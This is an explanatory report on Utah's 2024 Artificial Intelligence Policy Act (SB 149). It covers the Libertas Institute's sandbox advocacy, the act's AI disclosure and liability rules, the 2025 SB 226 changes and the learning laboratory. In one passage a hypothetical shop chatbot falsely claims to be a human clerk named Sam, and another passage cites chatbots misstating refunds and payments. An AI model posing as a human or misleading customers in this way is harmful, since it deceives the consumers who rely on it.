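# The Libertas Institute and Utah's 2024 Artificial Intelligence Policy Act (SB 149)

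## What is the Libertas Institute, and what had it sought in Utah before 2024?

Utah Senate Bill 149 of 2024 (SB 149), "Artificial Intelligence Amendments", enacted the state's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act. Senator Kirk Cullimore sponsored it, and when it became law in March 2024, Utah was one of the first US states to regulate how businesses use generative AI, which answers people in unscripted, human-like language. The act requires some businesses to disclose their use of AI and stops companies from blaming the AI when they break consumer law. It also created a state office that can relax rules for firms testing AI products, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. The Libertas Institute, a free-market think tank in Lehi, Utah, had promoted sandboxes for years. It later praised SB 149, but that doesn't show it was behind the law, because Utah already had sandboxes by 2024 and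 a legislator who wanted another could have borrowed from the state's own statutes without a think tank's help. Any judgment of Libertas's influence on SB 149 therefore depends heavily on what it had done for those earlier programs.

### The organization

Connor Boyack, who writes the Tuttle Twins books, founded Libertas in 2011 and is its president. As of September 2025, Ballotpedia's *Libertas Institute* lists Michael Melendez as executive vice president, Jason Chipman as director of public policy, and a five-member board led by John Pestana. The institute organizes its work around five principles: free enterprise, personal freedom, alternatives to criminal punishment, freedom to innovate in education, and privacy. Its interest in sandboxes falls under free enterprise, which for Libertas includes removing regulations it thinks needlessly obstruct trade and innovation.

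Libertas's revenue rose from about $30,000 in 2012 to $2.7 million in 2019, then jumped to $9.1 million in 2020 and reached $15.1 million in 2024. Ballotpedia takes these figures from ProPublica and lists yearly totals without donors. Libertas works on family education as well as policy, so its revenue doesn't show how much it spends on lobbying.

The institute calls its method "Nail It and Scale It." It works to pass a reform in Utah, where lawmakers are receptive, then helps allies in other states pass the same thing. In Utah, it publishes policy briefs, op-eds, and web pages for or against particular bills, and its staff speak at committee hearings. Libertas Institute's *All-Inclusive Regulatory Sandbox*, a campaign page for a 2021 bill, lists as further reading a brief titled *Utah Innovates* and op-eds in the state's two main newspapers. In The Salt Lake Tribune, Boyack (2021) argued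 that the bill would help Utah recover from the pandemic.

Rees Empey, the institute's senior director of state government affairs, handles the work outside Utah. Empey (2024) gave formally neutral testimony on a Kansas sandbox bill in March 2024. Returning the next February, Empey (2025) described the job as taking policies that Libertas had "helped usher through the Utah State Legislature" to other states.

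### How a regulatory sandbox works

A sandbox lets a business sell a product for a limited time while the state holds off enforcing rules that would otherwise forbid it. Officials watch the trial, and the state can use the results to decide whether to keep those rules.

Libertas's standard example is Otmo, a company that Alex Carter started in 2017 as an alternative to extended car warranties. Members paid a monthly fee and shared the cost of repairs, much as members of health care sharing groups cover one another's medical bills. Utah's Insurance Department intervened, and Otmo closed. Accounts differ on how the department became involved. Libertas Institute's *Groundbreaking Regulatory Sandbox Law Scaling Across the Country* says that Carter asked the regulators for guidance and received a cease-and-desist order. In *The Pathway to Dynamic Regulatory Reform* (2023), a presentation on sandboxes,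 Carter says that the department looked into the company and found that "we weren't complying with the regulations to be a warranty company". Atlas Network's *Libertas Institute's regulatory sandbox project named a finalist* (2021) adds that a rival insurer probably complained, but offers no evidence.

Utah Legislature's *Regulatory Sandbox Program Amendments* (2021) created the state's universal sandbox, which is open to businesses in almost any industry. If a firm like Otmo had applied, it would have had to describe its product, list each law it wanted the state to waive (here, the licensing rules for warranty companies), and explain how customers would benefit, what risks they would run, and how it would protect them if the trial failed. This example is hypothetical because the act at first left insurance products to a separate program.

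Within five business days, the Office of Regulatory Relief, which runs the sandbox, would pass the application to every agency that regulates the business. The Insurance Department would then have 30 days, or 35 on request, to report what harm the rule prevents and recommend for or against the application. The department might answer that the rules ensure a company selling warranties can pay for the repairs it has promised. If it missed the deadline, the office's director would have to assume that it had no objection. An agency can also block an application outright, but unless federal standards are at stake, it must show a substantial risk to public health or safety or an unreasonable expense for taxpayers. Financial loss to customers is not one of those grounds, so in Otmo's case the decision would probably rest with the director, after advice from an 11-member committee made up of six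 business representatives, three members from regulatory agencies, and two legislators.

If the director approved, the firm and the office would sign an agreement naming the rules that the state would not enforce. The trial would run for 12 months and could be extended by up to 12 more. Only Utah residents could be customers. Before they bought, the firm would have to tell them that the product was a test, that the firm had no license, when the trial would end and where to complain. The firm would also have to report every quarter and notify the office of any incident that harmed a customer.

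Within 30 days of leaving the sandbox, the firm would file a final report covering harms, lawsuits and complaints. Agencies can recommend reforms based on the trial, and the office sends a legislative committee an annual report on which laws to change permanently. Unless someone changes the waived rule, it applies to the firm again after the trial. Empey's pitch in Kansas emphasized that companies would leave the sandbox for a regulatory environment that their own trials had helped to reform.

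### Utah's sandboxes and Libertas's part in them

Libertas says that it helped Utah create sandboxes for financial technology, insurance and the court system, and then "got the legislature to pass" the universal sandbox. It also says that it "developed" the regulatory sandbox in response to Otmo's closure. That claim is wrong if it means the general concept. When Utah opened its first sandbox in July 2019, the Utah Department of Commerce's announcement, *Utah 2nd state to launch Regulatory Sandbox* (2019), listed Arizona, the United Kingdom, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Australia as places that already had one.

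That first program covered financial technology. Representative Marc Roberts sponsored the bill that created it, House Bill 378 (HB 378), and Governor Gary Herbert signed it on March 25, 2019. Consumer Finance Monitor (2019) counted it as the third such state law, after Arizona's and Wyoming's; the Department of Commerce's "2nd" refers to launches. Libertas Institute's *HB 378* shows that Libertas supported the bill, but not that it wrote it. The version described there is broader than the one that passed. It has a committee in the governor's economic development office give firms a temporary "permission slip", and it covers peer-to-peer companies as well as financial ones. Utah Legislature's *Regulatory Sandbox* (2019), a comparison of drafts, shows that Roberts removed the peer-to-peer services. The program ended up in the Department of Commerce.

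Brian Knight of another think tank, the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, had spoken with one of the bill's sponsors "in an educational capacity", according to the author's note in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Utah positions itself as a financial tech leader* (2019). LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2019) shows that Cullimore, who later sponsored SB 149, sat on the Senate committee that recommended HB 378 by six votes to none, with two members absent. He had therefore come across the sandbox idea through routine committee work at least five years before SB 149.

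The evidence of Libertas's involvement is better for insurance, because it comes from an independent record. Representative Adam Robertson's HB 402 created a sandbox in the Insurance Department, the same agency that had dealt with Otmo. According to the Utah Legislature's minutes of the House committee hearing, Carter, the businessman whose story Libertas was telling, spoke for the bill, and so did James Czerniawski, a technology policy analyst at Libertas. The Senate passed the bill 27–1 and the House gave it final approval 63–11, by the count in LegiScan's *UT HB0402* (2020). The governor signed it on March 24, 2020.

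The claim that the Libertas Institute helped create the sandbox is much weaker for legal services. The Utah Supreme Court created that sandbox itself, without a bill. According to the court's *Supreme Court Regulatory Reform* (2020), it set up a working group on regulatory reform in August 2018, received the group's report a year later, and established the program through its Standing Order 15, which took effect on August 14, 2020. A Libertas post from the 2020 legislative session credits the plan to the courts. The same post mentions urging sandboxes on "legislators and regulators", so Libertas may have encouraged the judges, and it defended the program in later posts. But such encouragement is hard to trace, and it falls well short of helping to create the program.

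Libertas's claim is strongest for the universal sandbox. Representative Cory Maloy, a Republican from Lehi, sponsored HB 217 in 2021. The Utah Legislature's minutes of the House committee hearing that January record that Maloy presented the bill "with the assistance of" Czerniawski, a closer role than signing up to speak in support. Czerniawski spoke for it again before a Senate committee on February 9, where Knight also appeared, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Government Operations and Political Subdivisions Standing Committee* (2021). The governor signed the bill on March 22, according to Plural's *H.B. 217 Regulatory Sandbox Program Amendments* (2021).

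Allies give Libertas the credit too. Atlas Network, an international association of free-market groups, wrote that Libertas "secured" the law's passage and named the project a finalist for a $100,000 prize. Libertas is an Atlas partner, so this adds little evidence. A hostile column in The Salt Lake Tribune, *Utah takes big step on deregulation* (Gehrke, 2021), is more useful. It called the bill "the product of the libertarian Libertas Institute", but also listed other backers, including Governor Spencer Cox, the House speaker, the Salt Lake Chamber and the technology association Silicon Slopes. Given that support and the absence of votes against the bill, it is difficult to know whether it needed Libertas to pass. It seems safe to say that Libertas helped to shape and present it.

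The law then spread to other states, as the "Scale It" half of the method requires. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which circulates model bills among state lawmakers, published the *Universal Regulatory Sandbox Act*, whose advisory committee has exactly the same makeup as Utah's. By Empey's count in February 2025, Arizona, Kentucky and Missouri had joined Utah in running universal sandboxes, and the country had eleven more for particular industries.

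### Who bears the risk

The main objection to sandboxes is that they suspend rules that usually protect somebody, and customers carry the risk during a trial while the company gets the benefit. Gehrke saw some use in the idea. Utah had once kept Tesla from opening a dealership, and a trial might have settled that fight more sensibly than lobbyists did. But HB 217 covered nearly everything, from food and day care rules to professional licensing, and it let an appointed official suspend laws the legislature had passed. The advisory committee could meet in private, and parts of each application were confidential.

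In an interview for *What is a 'regulatory sandbox'?* (Dudley, 2021), Maloy replied that the state would not waive rules on public or consumer safety. The enacted text does not ban such waivers outright. Instead, the office has to weigh the risk to consumers against the likely benefit, and the director may refuse any application for any reason. The state cannot, however, waive a law if doing so would keep an injured customer from seeking restitution. Companies stay liable in civil court and have no immunity for crimes, and the office can end a trial at any time.

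Several of these protections help consumers only after they have been harmed. Customers owed restitution can recover only what the company is able to pay, and the act neither requires a bond nor limits the number of customers in a trial. If a company like Otmo ran out of money while in the sandbox, its members would have a good claim but no money to recover. Knight, who favored sandboxes, conceded that failed experiments could hurt consumers and also worried that a waiver gives one firm an advantage over its competitors. Utah addresses that second concern by counting a competitor's presence in the sandbox as a reason to admit another applicant.

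Legislators addressed part of the secrecy complaint a year later. The Utah Legislature's *Regulatory Sandbox Program Amendments* (2022), or HB 243, opened the advisory committee's meetings to the public. It also let financial and insurance firms into the universal sandbox.

Neither side's predictions have been tested much. In early 2021 Benjamin Hart, the deputy director of the state's economic development office, told Dudley that nobody had yet applied to the three existing sandboxes. Utah Supreme Court's *Sandbox Authorization Packet* (2020) shows that Hart was wrong about legal services, where the court had authorized a firm called LawHQ the previous September, but Gehrke also reported that no business had used the financial sandbox. Atlas Network's statement later that year that Utah's sandboxes had helped "dozens of companies" is plausible only if most of them were in the legal program.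 Empey put the number of participants across all fifteen states with sandboxes at around thirty in February 2025, and Empey (2025) told a Kansas Senate committee in March that it was around forty. Empey attributed the low numbers to many programs being new and to some companies learning from sandbox staff that they could operate legally without a waiver. Libertas had a different complaint about Utah. Libertas Institute's *HB 91*, a page on a 2024 bill to amend the universal sandbox, objected that state agencies could still block applications that the director and the advisory committee wanted to approve.

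## What did SB 149 make businesses disclose, and who is liable when AI misleads?

Utah's earlier sandbox laws mostly relaxed rules. SB 149 could also relax rules, through its learning laboratory, but it placed new duties on businesses that use generative AI to deal with the public. These duties took effect on May 1, 2024. The final text of the act, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), defines generative AI as a system that learns from data, interacts with people through text, audio or visuals, and produces unscripted, human-like output with little or no human oversight. This definition covers a chatbot built on a language model but not a phone menu that plays recorded answers.

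### Two duties to disclose

Most businesses had to disclose their AI only if a customer asked. This duty covered anyone who used generative AI to interact with a person in connection with a law that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. Utah Code's *Consumer protection division established* (2025) listed 30 such laws, on subjects from ticket sales to online dating. The broadest, the Consumer Sales Practices Act, bans deception in consumer sales generally, so the duty covered even an ordinary shop with a chatbot. If a customer asked or otherwise prompted the chatbot, the business had to "clearly and conspicuously disclose" that the customer was dealing with AI and not a human.

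People in regulated occupations had to disclose "prominently", without being asked, when a person was interacting with AI as part of their services. These occupations require a license or certification under the state's Department of Commerce. Cozen O'Connor's *Utah to Require Disclosure of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists accounting, various medical professions, court reporting and interior design as examples. Providers had to make the disclosure aloud at the start of a spoken conversation, or by electronic message before a written exchange.

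The act states that it does not let anyone provide licensed services through AI without meeting the occupation's requirements, so a company with no doctors could not practice medicine through a chatbot simply by disclosing that it was AI.

### Blaming the AI

Under SB 149, a business that breaks one of the division's consumer laws cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the illegal statement, committed the illegal act or helped with it. *Utah's Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2024), the sponsors' slides for a Senate committee, gives the example of a consultancy that can't blame its AI for producing a prohibited likeness of a famous person while generating advertisements in real time.

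The rule matters only if somebody shows that the business broke an existing law. It does not make any new kind of statement illegal. Brandon Reilly, a lawyer at the firm Manatt, similarly described the bill to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, as a clarification that existing laws apply to generative AI.

Under SB 149's operative text, a business whose chatbot gives customers false information about a product is equally exposed to liability whether or not the chatbot discloses that it is AI. The summary at the top of the bill is misleading on this point. It describes liability for AI that violates consumer law "if not properly disclosed", which suggests that a business could protect itself by disclosing.

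Under a parallel provision in the criminal code, a court may find someone guilty who commits an offense with the aid of generative AI, or who intentionally prompts or otherwise causes the AI to commit it. The first part changes little, since a fraudster who writes letters with a chatbot was already committing fraud. The second part rules out the defense that the AI was the real offender because it sent the letters itself. The sponsors' slides describe a test of whether the AI was under the person's direct or indirect control, but the enacted provision contains no such test. The provision probably doesn't cover a business whose chatbot does something criminal that nobody there intended.

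### Fines and lawsuits

The division's director can impose an administrative fine of up to $2,500 for each violation of the disclosure duties. The act doesn't define whether violations are counted by message, conversation or customer, so a business can't calculate its maximum fine in advance.

The division can also go to court, where a judge may:

- declare the practice illegal or order the business to stop it;
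- impose a fine of up to $2,500 per violation;
- make the business give up money it received through the violation, and pay that money to the people it injured;
- award any other relief that seems reasonable and necessary.

If the division wins a judgment or an injunction, the business must also pay the division's legal and investigative costs. Each violation of an order carries a further penalty of up to $5,000, which the attorney general can seek on the division's behalf.

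As Cozen O'Connor noted, SB 149 itself gave customers no right to sue and left enforcement to the division. But a customer deceived by a chatbot could already sue under the Consumer Sales Practices Act. According to FindLaw (2025), a customer who won could at that time recover the greater of actual losses or $2,000, plus court costs.

### A shop and a clinic under the 2024 text

A shop's chatbot might tell a customer that they can return a coat within 90 days for a full refund, when the shop's policy allows only 14. If the customer brings the coat back after a month, the shop may refuse to take it. The Consumer Sales Practices Act lists false claims about a buyer's "rights, remedies, or obligations" among its deceptive practices, and SB 149 prevents the shop from using the defense that the AI made the claim.

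The shop had a better argument, though. In 2024 the list covered only a supplier that acted "knowingly or intentionally", and SB 149 reprinted those words unchanged. The owner could say that nobody at the shop knew what the chatbot was telling people, a defense SB 149 doesn't mention. The division might reply that the act also bans deceptive practices in general and that the list doesn't limit that ban, but the text doesn't settle whether the general ban also requires intent. The division's case would be much stronger if customers had already complained and the shop had left the chatbot running. The rule against blaming AI was therefore weaker than it sounds when a chatbot invented something for the first time and nobody at the shop noticed.

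The shop had no duty to announce the chatbot. But if the customer had asked whether a person was replying and the chatbot had claimed to be a clerk named Sam, the shop would have committed a separate violation, punishable by a fine of up to $2,500.

The clinic's case is simpler. Its doctors hold state licenses, and its chatbot asks patients about their symptoms and suggests what to do without identifying itself as AI. The clinic is in violation from the first message, even if no patient asks whether the chatbot is AI and all the advice is sound. If forty patients use the chatbot and each counts as one violation, the maximum administrative fine is $100,000. A chatbot that only books appointments is harder to classify because the duty applied to AI used "in the provision of regulated services", and it is unclear from the act whether scheduling counts.

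### The argument over disclosure

The sponsors defended the bill partly as a way to prevent deception. Their slides describe a customer who gets a text message from the outdoor retailer REI offering financing and can't tell whether a person sent it. They wrote that the AI "must answer honestly." They also argued that people should be told without having to ask in sensitive settings, such as when a licensed mental health company uses an AI tool to approach potential clients at a public school. This second argument seems stronger. Patients trust a clinic's advice largely because a licensed person is responsible for it, and they won't ask whether they're dealing with a machine if they have no reason to suspect it.

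The House passed the bill with few objections and no votes against it. The final House debate and vote took less than seven minutes, according to the bill's official history, the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 149 Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024). Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* quotes a speech in which Representative Joel Briscoe, a Democrat, called the bill "the kind of forward-looking legislation that we sometimes don't see". Representative Jefferson Moss, the House sponsor, said that it balanced consumer protection with support for the state's AI industry, according to Citizen Portal's *Utah House approves AI disclosure, creates regulatory lab in sweeping bill* (2024), a machine-written summary that may contain errors. The wording of the disclosure duties did not change between the version the Legislature published in January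 and the one the governor signed in March.

Lawyers also questioned the act's wording. Cozen O'Connor called the definition of generative AI "relatively broad" because it covered many commonly used chatbots. Burgher Gray's *The New Frontier of Consumer Protection Law* (2024) criticized the act for not explaining what "clear and conspicuous" disclosure means. A shop couldn't be sure, for instance, whether a small "AI assistant" label in the corner of the chat window was enough. Byte Back (2024), a legal blog, noted that the act also did not say how a business should answer a customer who asks. But Taylor English's *Utah Bill Would Add AI Regulations to Its Consumer Protection Law* described the requirements as "fairly low hurdles".

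In February 2025, Cullimore, the bill's own sponsor, called the law "a little broad" and too "onerous" for small businesses such as salons and barber shops (Sollitt, 2025, *Utah lawmaker looks to rollback ‘onerous’ AI regulation for these businesses*). Utah licenses barbers and hairdressers, so they fell under the same upfront disclosure duty as doctors. Adding one line of text is easy for a barber, but it does little for a customer arranging a haircut, and forgetting it could cost the barber $2,500 each time.

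An objection from the other direction, which matters more for consumers, is that a duty to answer when asked helps only people who already have doubts. A customer whom the AI has completely fooled will never ask, unlike the REI customer in the slides, who is unsure.

### What SB 226 changed

Cullimore's revision, SB 226, took effect on May 7, 2025. The bill, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025), replaced the 2024 section on disclosure and liability with a new chapter. It kept the rule against blaming AI word for word and left the fines unchanged, but narrowed the disclosure duties in several ways.

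The new definition covers only systems designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer. This excludes routine appointment reminders that an AI writes and sends by text (Davis Polk, *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*, 2025).

The duty to answer now applies only to suppliers in consumer transactions. Alston & Bird, a law firm, notes that the duty previously also covered dealings between businesses and with employees. The customer must also make "a clear and unambiguous request" to know whether a human or an AI is replying. A customer who typed "this sounds like a robot" arguably triggered disclosure under the 2024 text, but a business could probably ignore that remark now.

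In regulated occupations, the upfront duty applies only to "high-risk" interactions. An interaction is high-risk if the AI collects sensitive personal information, such as health, financial or biometric data. It is also high-risk if the AI gives personalized advice or information that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant personal decision, including financial, legal, medical or mental health advice. The division can add other uses by rule. Knobbe Martens' *Utah SB 226 Compliance Chart* (2025) concludes that a contractor who offers a client an AI program for choosing window shades, for example, probably does not need to disclose it.

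Davis Wright Tremaine's *Utah Enacts Multiple Laws Amending and Expanding the State's Regulation* stresses that the duty binds only regulated occupations, so high risk alone does not trigger it. If a software company with no licensed staff offers a chatbot that gives budgeting advice, the company has to identify the AI only when a user clearly asks. News coverage has sometimes overstated the rule by describing it as covering any chatbot that gives legal, financial or medical advice.

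SB 226 also added a safe harbor that bars the division from taking enforcement action over a failure to disclose if the AI clearly and conspicuously identifies itself at the start of the interaction and throughout it. A doctor who doesn't disclose the AI is therefore protected if the chatbot identifies itself, as Knobbe Martens explains. This gives businesses a simple way to avoid deciding whether a use is high-risk or a question is clear enough, and it may lead some of them to label chatbots that the law would let them leave unlabeled. The act still doesn't define "prominent" or "conspicuous", which was already a complaint, but the division may now make rules on which forms of disclosure qualify for the safe harbor.

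The July 2027 repeal date in SB 226 applies only to the chapter that contains the Office of AI Policy and the learning laboratory. The disclosure chapter has no expiry date, although Davis Wright Tremaine and Davis Polk both describe the law as expiring in 2027. SB 226 also repealed the section that held the 2024 definition of generative AI without amending the criminal provision that relied on it. A later bill may have fixed this, but if not, a defense lawyer could raise the missing definition in court.

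### The same two cases in late 2026

The disclosure rules are now in Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The Utah Legislature's *Consumer Protection Modifications* (2026) added that chapter to the list of laws the division enforces but did not change the disclosure duties.

For the shop with the invented refund policy, the important changes came from outside SB 226, apparently from a separate bill that year, the Utah Legislature's *Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025). The list of deceptive practices in Utah Code's *Deceptive act or practice by supplier* (2025) no longer contains the words "knowingly or intentionally", so ignorance, the shop's best argument in 2024, is no longer an obvious defense. The chatbot made a false claim about the customer's rights, and the shop can't blame the AI. The safe harbor doesn't help either, because it covers only failures to disclose.

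The customer may still decide not to sue. Under Utah Code's *Actions by consumer* (2025), a customer who wins recovers actual damages plus court costs, without the old $2,000 minimum. For the coat, the customer would probably recover at most $180, though the court may add a reasonable attorney's fee. If the shop proves that it made a genuine error despite reasonable precautions, the customer can recover only the shop's unjust profit. A shop that tested its chatbot and checked its answers could use this provision to reduce what it owes, though AI error is no defense to the violation itself. The 2025 changes made such a case easier to win but, for small purchases, hardly worth bringing, which leaves more of the enforcement to the division.

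The clinic is still in violation. Its chatbot collects health data and gives medical advice, either of which makes the interaction high-risk. The maximum administrative fine for forty patients is still $100,000, assuming each patient counts as one violation. The clinic could have avoided all of this by having the chatbot identify itself at the start and throughout. The current text puts the duty on "an individual providing services", where the 2024 act said "a person", so the clinic might argue that its doctors are responsible, not the company. A chatbot that only books appointments no longer has to be disclosed upfront, unless it collects health data by asking for the reason for the visit.

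If the clinic's chatbot offers something like therapy, a stricter law applies. Utah Code's *Disclosure requirements* (2025) requires the supplier of a mental health chatbot to disclose that the chatbot is AI before a user can access its features, again at the start of any interaction after the user has been away for seven days, and whenever the user asks.

Whether the clinic's patients could sue is less settled. Davis Polk wrote after the amendments that the act gives individuals no right to sue, and the disclosure chapter contains none. But under that chapter, any violation also breaches the Consumer Sales Practices Act's general ban on deception, and that act lets consumers sue for losses. On a plain reading, a patient who lost money because the clinic hid its AI has a claim, though it would rarely be worth much because silence about AI seldom causes a measurable loss. The Consumer Sales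 Practices Act excludes claims for personal injury, according to an unofficial copy of the Utah Code, so a patient injured by bad medical advice would have to rely on other law, such as malpractice.

The division does not appear to have announced any case under the AI provisions by late 2026, although it may have settled complaints quietly. The closest example is in KSL's *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws*. Robert Brown's air conditioner failed, and Brown's home warranty company sent a message agreeing to pay $3,000. When the money didn't come, an employee said the message was from a new AI system that was "miscommunicating to a lot of people". Katie Hass, the division's director, told the station that "'The chatbot did it,' is not going to be an excuse" for deceptive practices in Utah. A call from KSL's reporter, rather than a fine or a lawsuit, got Brown paid.

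## Who shaped SB 149, and what part did Libertas play?

No public record connects Libertas with the writing of SB 149. The sponsors developed the bill with the Utah Department of Commerce, and the text barely changed after it became public. Anyone who influenced the bill therefore probably did so privately in 2023, and committee minutes and vote counts would not show it.

### From task force to law

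In May 2023 the Business and Labor Interim Committee, which studies policy between legislative sessions, added artificial intelligence to its topics for the year, according to the Utah Legislature's *Interim Highlights* (2023). The next month Cullimore and Moss assembled an AI task force. TechBuzz News (2024), a Utah technology site, describes its members as legislative leaders, AI entrepreneurs, academic researchers and executive branch officials. Besides the sponsors, it names only Margaret Busse, executive director of the Department of Commerce. The group consulted AI experts "from Utah and around the world", a description that could include almost anyone, and settled on three goals: to foster innovation, protect citizens, and observe and learn. The sponsors do not appear to have published a full list of members. The State of Utah's *Pro-Human AI Task Force* page names the members of a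 later task force, which Busse and Moss co-chair.

A public panel on June 2, 2023 gives some idea of what the sponsors were thinking at this stage. Moss moderated, and Cullimore and Busse were panelists. TechBuzz News' *Utah Policy Innovation Lab Explores AI Issues* lists the other panelists (two state officials, an academic and three company executives) and eight sponsoring organizations. Libertas is on neither list.

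*Utah lawmakers, tech leaders discuss potential regulation of artificial intelligence* (Beal-Cvetko, 2023) reports that Cullimore spoke mainly about protecting users' privacy and countering disinformation. In FOX 13 News' *Utah starts crafting policies to regulate artificial intelligence*, he said he wanted the public to be able to tell "what is AI-generated versus what is authentic", a goal close to the later disclosure duties. Neither report mentions him proposing a sandbox. Busse came closest to the idea of the learning laboratory, telling the panel that regulation needed "agility" because a government passes a law, thinks it has finished, "and then things change like that."

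The Department of Commerce stayed involved. Busse helped Cullimore present the bill to committees in both chambers. In April 2024, TechBuzz News (2024) said that the department "crafted SB 149", but this is weak evidence on its own because it was an aside in an article about a law school's AI teaching.

The Legislature published SB 149 on January 25, 2024. Its bill history lists Scott Elder, a lawyer on the Legislature's staff, as the drafting attorney. Cullimore proposed the only amendment on January 26. The Legislature's copy of the amendment shows that it corrected one cross-reference, which had pointed to a section the bill did not contain. The wrong number was probably left over from an earlier draft with a different structure. The Senate passed the bill 26–0 on February 13 and the House passed it 73–0 on February 28, with a few members absent each time. Governor Cox signed it on March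 13.

### Who spoke at the hearings

The Utah Legislature's *Minutes, Senate Business and Labor Standing Committee* (2024) list six speakers on February 8, besides Cullimore, Busse and Greg Whisenant, a policy adviser in Busse's department. Five spoke in favor:

- Ginger Chinn of the Salt Lake Chamber
- David Barney of ElizaChat, a mental health chatbot company
- Barclay Burns of Generative Impact, who had been on the June 2023 panel
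- Bo Nemelka of Intermountain Health
- Ryan Allenbach of Agreed Software

The sixth, Bree Jones of Gamezer Studio, spoke "to the bill", the minutes' usual phrase for testimony that takes no side.

Seven people spoke at the House hearing on February 20, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes, House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2024). Barney and Burns returned to support the bill, joined by Nate Sanders of the company Artifact; Zach Boyd, a professor at Brigham Young University; and John Wright and Gabby Wright, whose affiliations the minutes omit. Joe Ross, from a nonprofit AI developer, spoke without taking a side. Nobody opposed the bill at either hearing.

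Two of these witnesses later had roles in the program they supported. ElizaChat was the first company to apply for regulatory relief, and a company hoping for relief had an obvious reason to attend. Boyd now directs the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, according to its *Meet the Staff* page.

Libertas is not among the speakers at either hearing, although one of its staff testified before another committee that same afternoon. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes, House Business and Labor Standing Committee* (2024) record Jason Chipman, then the institute's director of government affairs, speaking in favor of SB 143, a bill on renewing service members' occupational licenses. Both committees were due to start at 4 p.m., so Chipman may have had to choose between them.

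Libertas's absence from the hearings doesn't prove much, because the institute often skipped hearings on bills it cared about. The committee that heard Chipman also took up HB 180, a short-term rental bill that Libertas opposed. Seven people spoke against it, none of them from Libertas. The Senate committee that heard SB 149 also considered an eyelash technician licensing bill that morning. Libertas supported that bill, but no outside speaker appeared.

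Minutes also leave out conversations around a hearing. On the day of SB 149's House hearing, Cullimore presented a housing bill to the House Business and Labor committee immediately before it reached SB 143, so he and Chipman were probably in the same room at nearly the same time. There is no evidence that they discussed AI, though the minutes wouldn't show it if they had.

### What Libertas was tracking

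Libertas Institute's own *Legislation Tracker* is better evidence than the minutes. It explains the institute's position on nearly 70 bills but doesn't include SB 149. The page is undated, though its bill numbers and descriptions match the 2024 session.

Libertas was plainly following sandbox legislation. In the tracker, it supported HB 91, which would have streamlined applications to the universal sandbox, and HB 282, which would have had the sandbox's office look for laws to reform on its own initiative. The institute also took positions on other technology bills. It opposed two on social media liability and one on age checks for phones and tablets, and it supported others on government surveillance, police use of DNA databases and cybersecurity training.

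The page could be an incomplete copy, or one saved before Libertas finished adding bills. But it includes Senate bills numbered as high as SB 266, so Libertas was probably still updating it after SB 149 became public. Perhaps Libertas liked the laboratory but not the new duties on businesses, and decided not to get involved. Or it may have worked on the bill quietly and seen no need for a public campaign, since nobody was opposing the bill. Still, if Libertas had helped design SB 149, it would have had good reason to list it next to two other sandbox bills.

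Libertas Institute's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Your State* has a similar gap. It lists Utah's sandbox laws from 2019 to 2022, including two education bills, but doesn't mention SB 149. This is weaker evidence, because Libertas may have stopped updating the list after 2022.

The law's sponsors and their allies don't credit Libertas either. *State leaders don't want to get 'behind the ball' on artificial intelligence* (Beal-Cvetko, 2024) reports that, in the week after the signing, Cullimore explained the act as a response to the state's slowness on privacy and social media. He had helped write Utah's social media rules for teenagers, and Libertas was opposing new bills in that field that same session, so he wasn't a reliable ally of the institute. *Utah Has Found the Right Middle Ground on Artificial Intelligence* (Cox and Busse, 2025) says the state developed the act with "leaders from industry,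 academia, and government". It mentions "libertarian groups" only as supporters of a different law, HB 452 of 2025, on AI in mental health.

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC, 2024) praised Cullimore and Moss and said that SB 149 had inspired its own model AI act, but it did not mention Libertas. ALEC had some reason to mention the institute if it knew of a role, because ALEC's universal sandbox model was built on a Utah program that Libertas had promoted. However, tributes to politicians rarely list everyone who helped them.

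### How the learning laboratory works

The learning laboratory is partly a research program. Under the Utah Legislature's enrolled text, the Office of AI Policy sets a "learning agenda" of AI policy areas it wants to study, and may consult agencies, companies and universities on it. The office can invite companies to take part or accept their applications, and it works with them to set benchmarks and judge the results. Before November 30 each year, it reports its findings and any laws it recommends to the interim committee that put AI on its study list in 2023.

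A participant can also apply for a regulatory mitigation agreement. It has to show the office that:

- it has the expertise to develop and test the technology responsibly;
- it has enough money to meet its obligations during the test;
- the possible benefits to consumers are substantial and may outweigh the risks of softer enforcement;
- it has an effective plan to monitor and reduce those risks;
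- the test is suitably limited in scale, scope and length.

Suppose a startup's AI prepares financial reports for small businesses, and it isn't clear whether some of that work legally requires a licensed accountant. The startup could ask for an agreement with the office and the agency that licenses accountants. The agreement might limit the trial to 200 Utah businesses, have an accountant check a sample of the reports, and give the startup 30 days to correct a violation before the state could fine it. Any law the agreement didn't expressly waive or modify would still apply. The startup would have to report any harm to consumers or privacy breach immediately, and the office could remove the startup at any time for any reason.

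Under the original act, the chapter containing the laboratory was due to expire on May 1, 2025, exactly a year after it took effect, so even a company that joined on the first day could barely have finished a 12-month trial. The 2025 amendments moved the expiration date to 2027.

### Compared with the universal sandbox

| | Universal sandbox | SB 149 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Businesses in almost any industry | Businesses using AI, selected partly for their relevance to the learning agenda |
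| Relief | The state waives or suspends named laws | Time to fix violations, lower civil fines, terms on when users get restitution, and other tailored terms |
| Decision | The director decides after agencies comment, though agencies can block some applications | The office makes an agreement together with the relevant agencies |
| Duration | 12 months, with up to 12 more | 12 months, with one 12-month extension |
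| Consumer protection | The company tells customers about the trial, and the state cannot waive a law if that would stop them seeking restitution | The agreement sets user limits and safeguards, and the office makes rules on what companies tell consumers |
| Reporting | Every quarter, after harmful incidents, and at the end | As the agreement requires, and immediately after harmful incidents |

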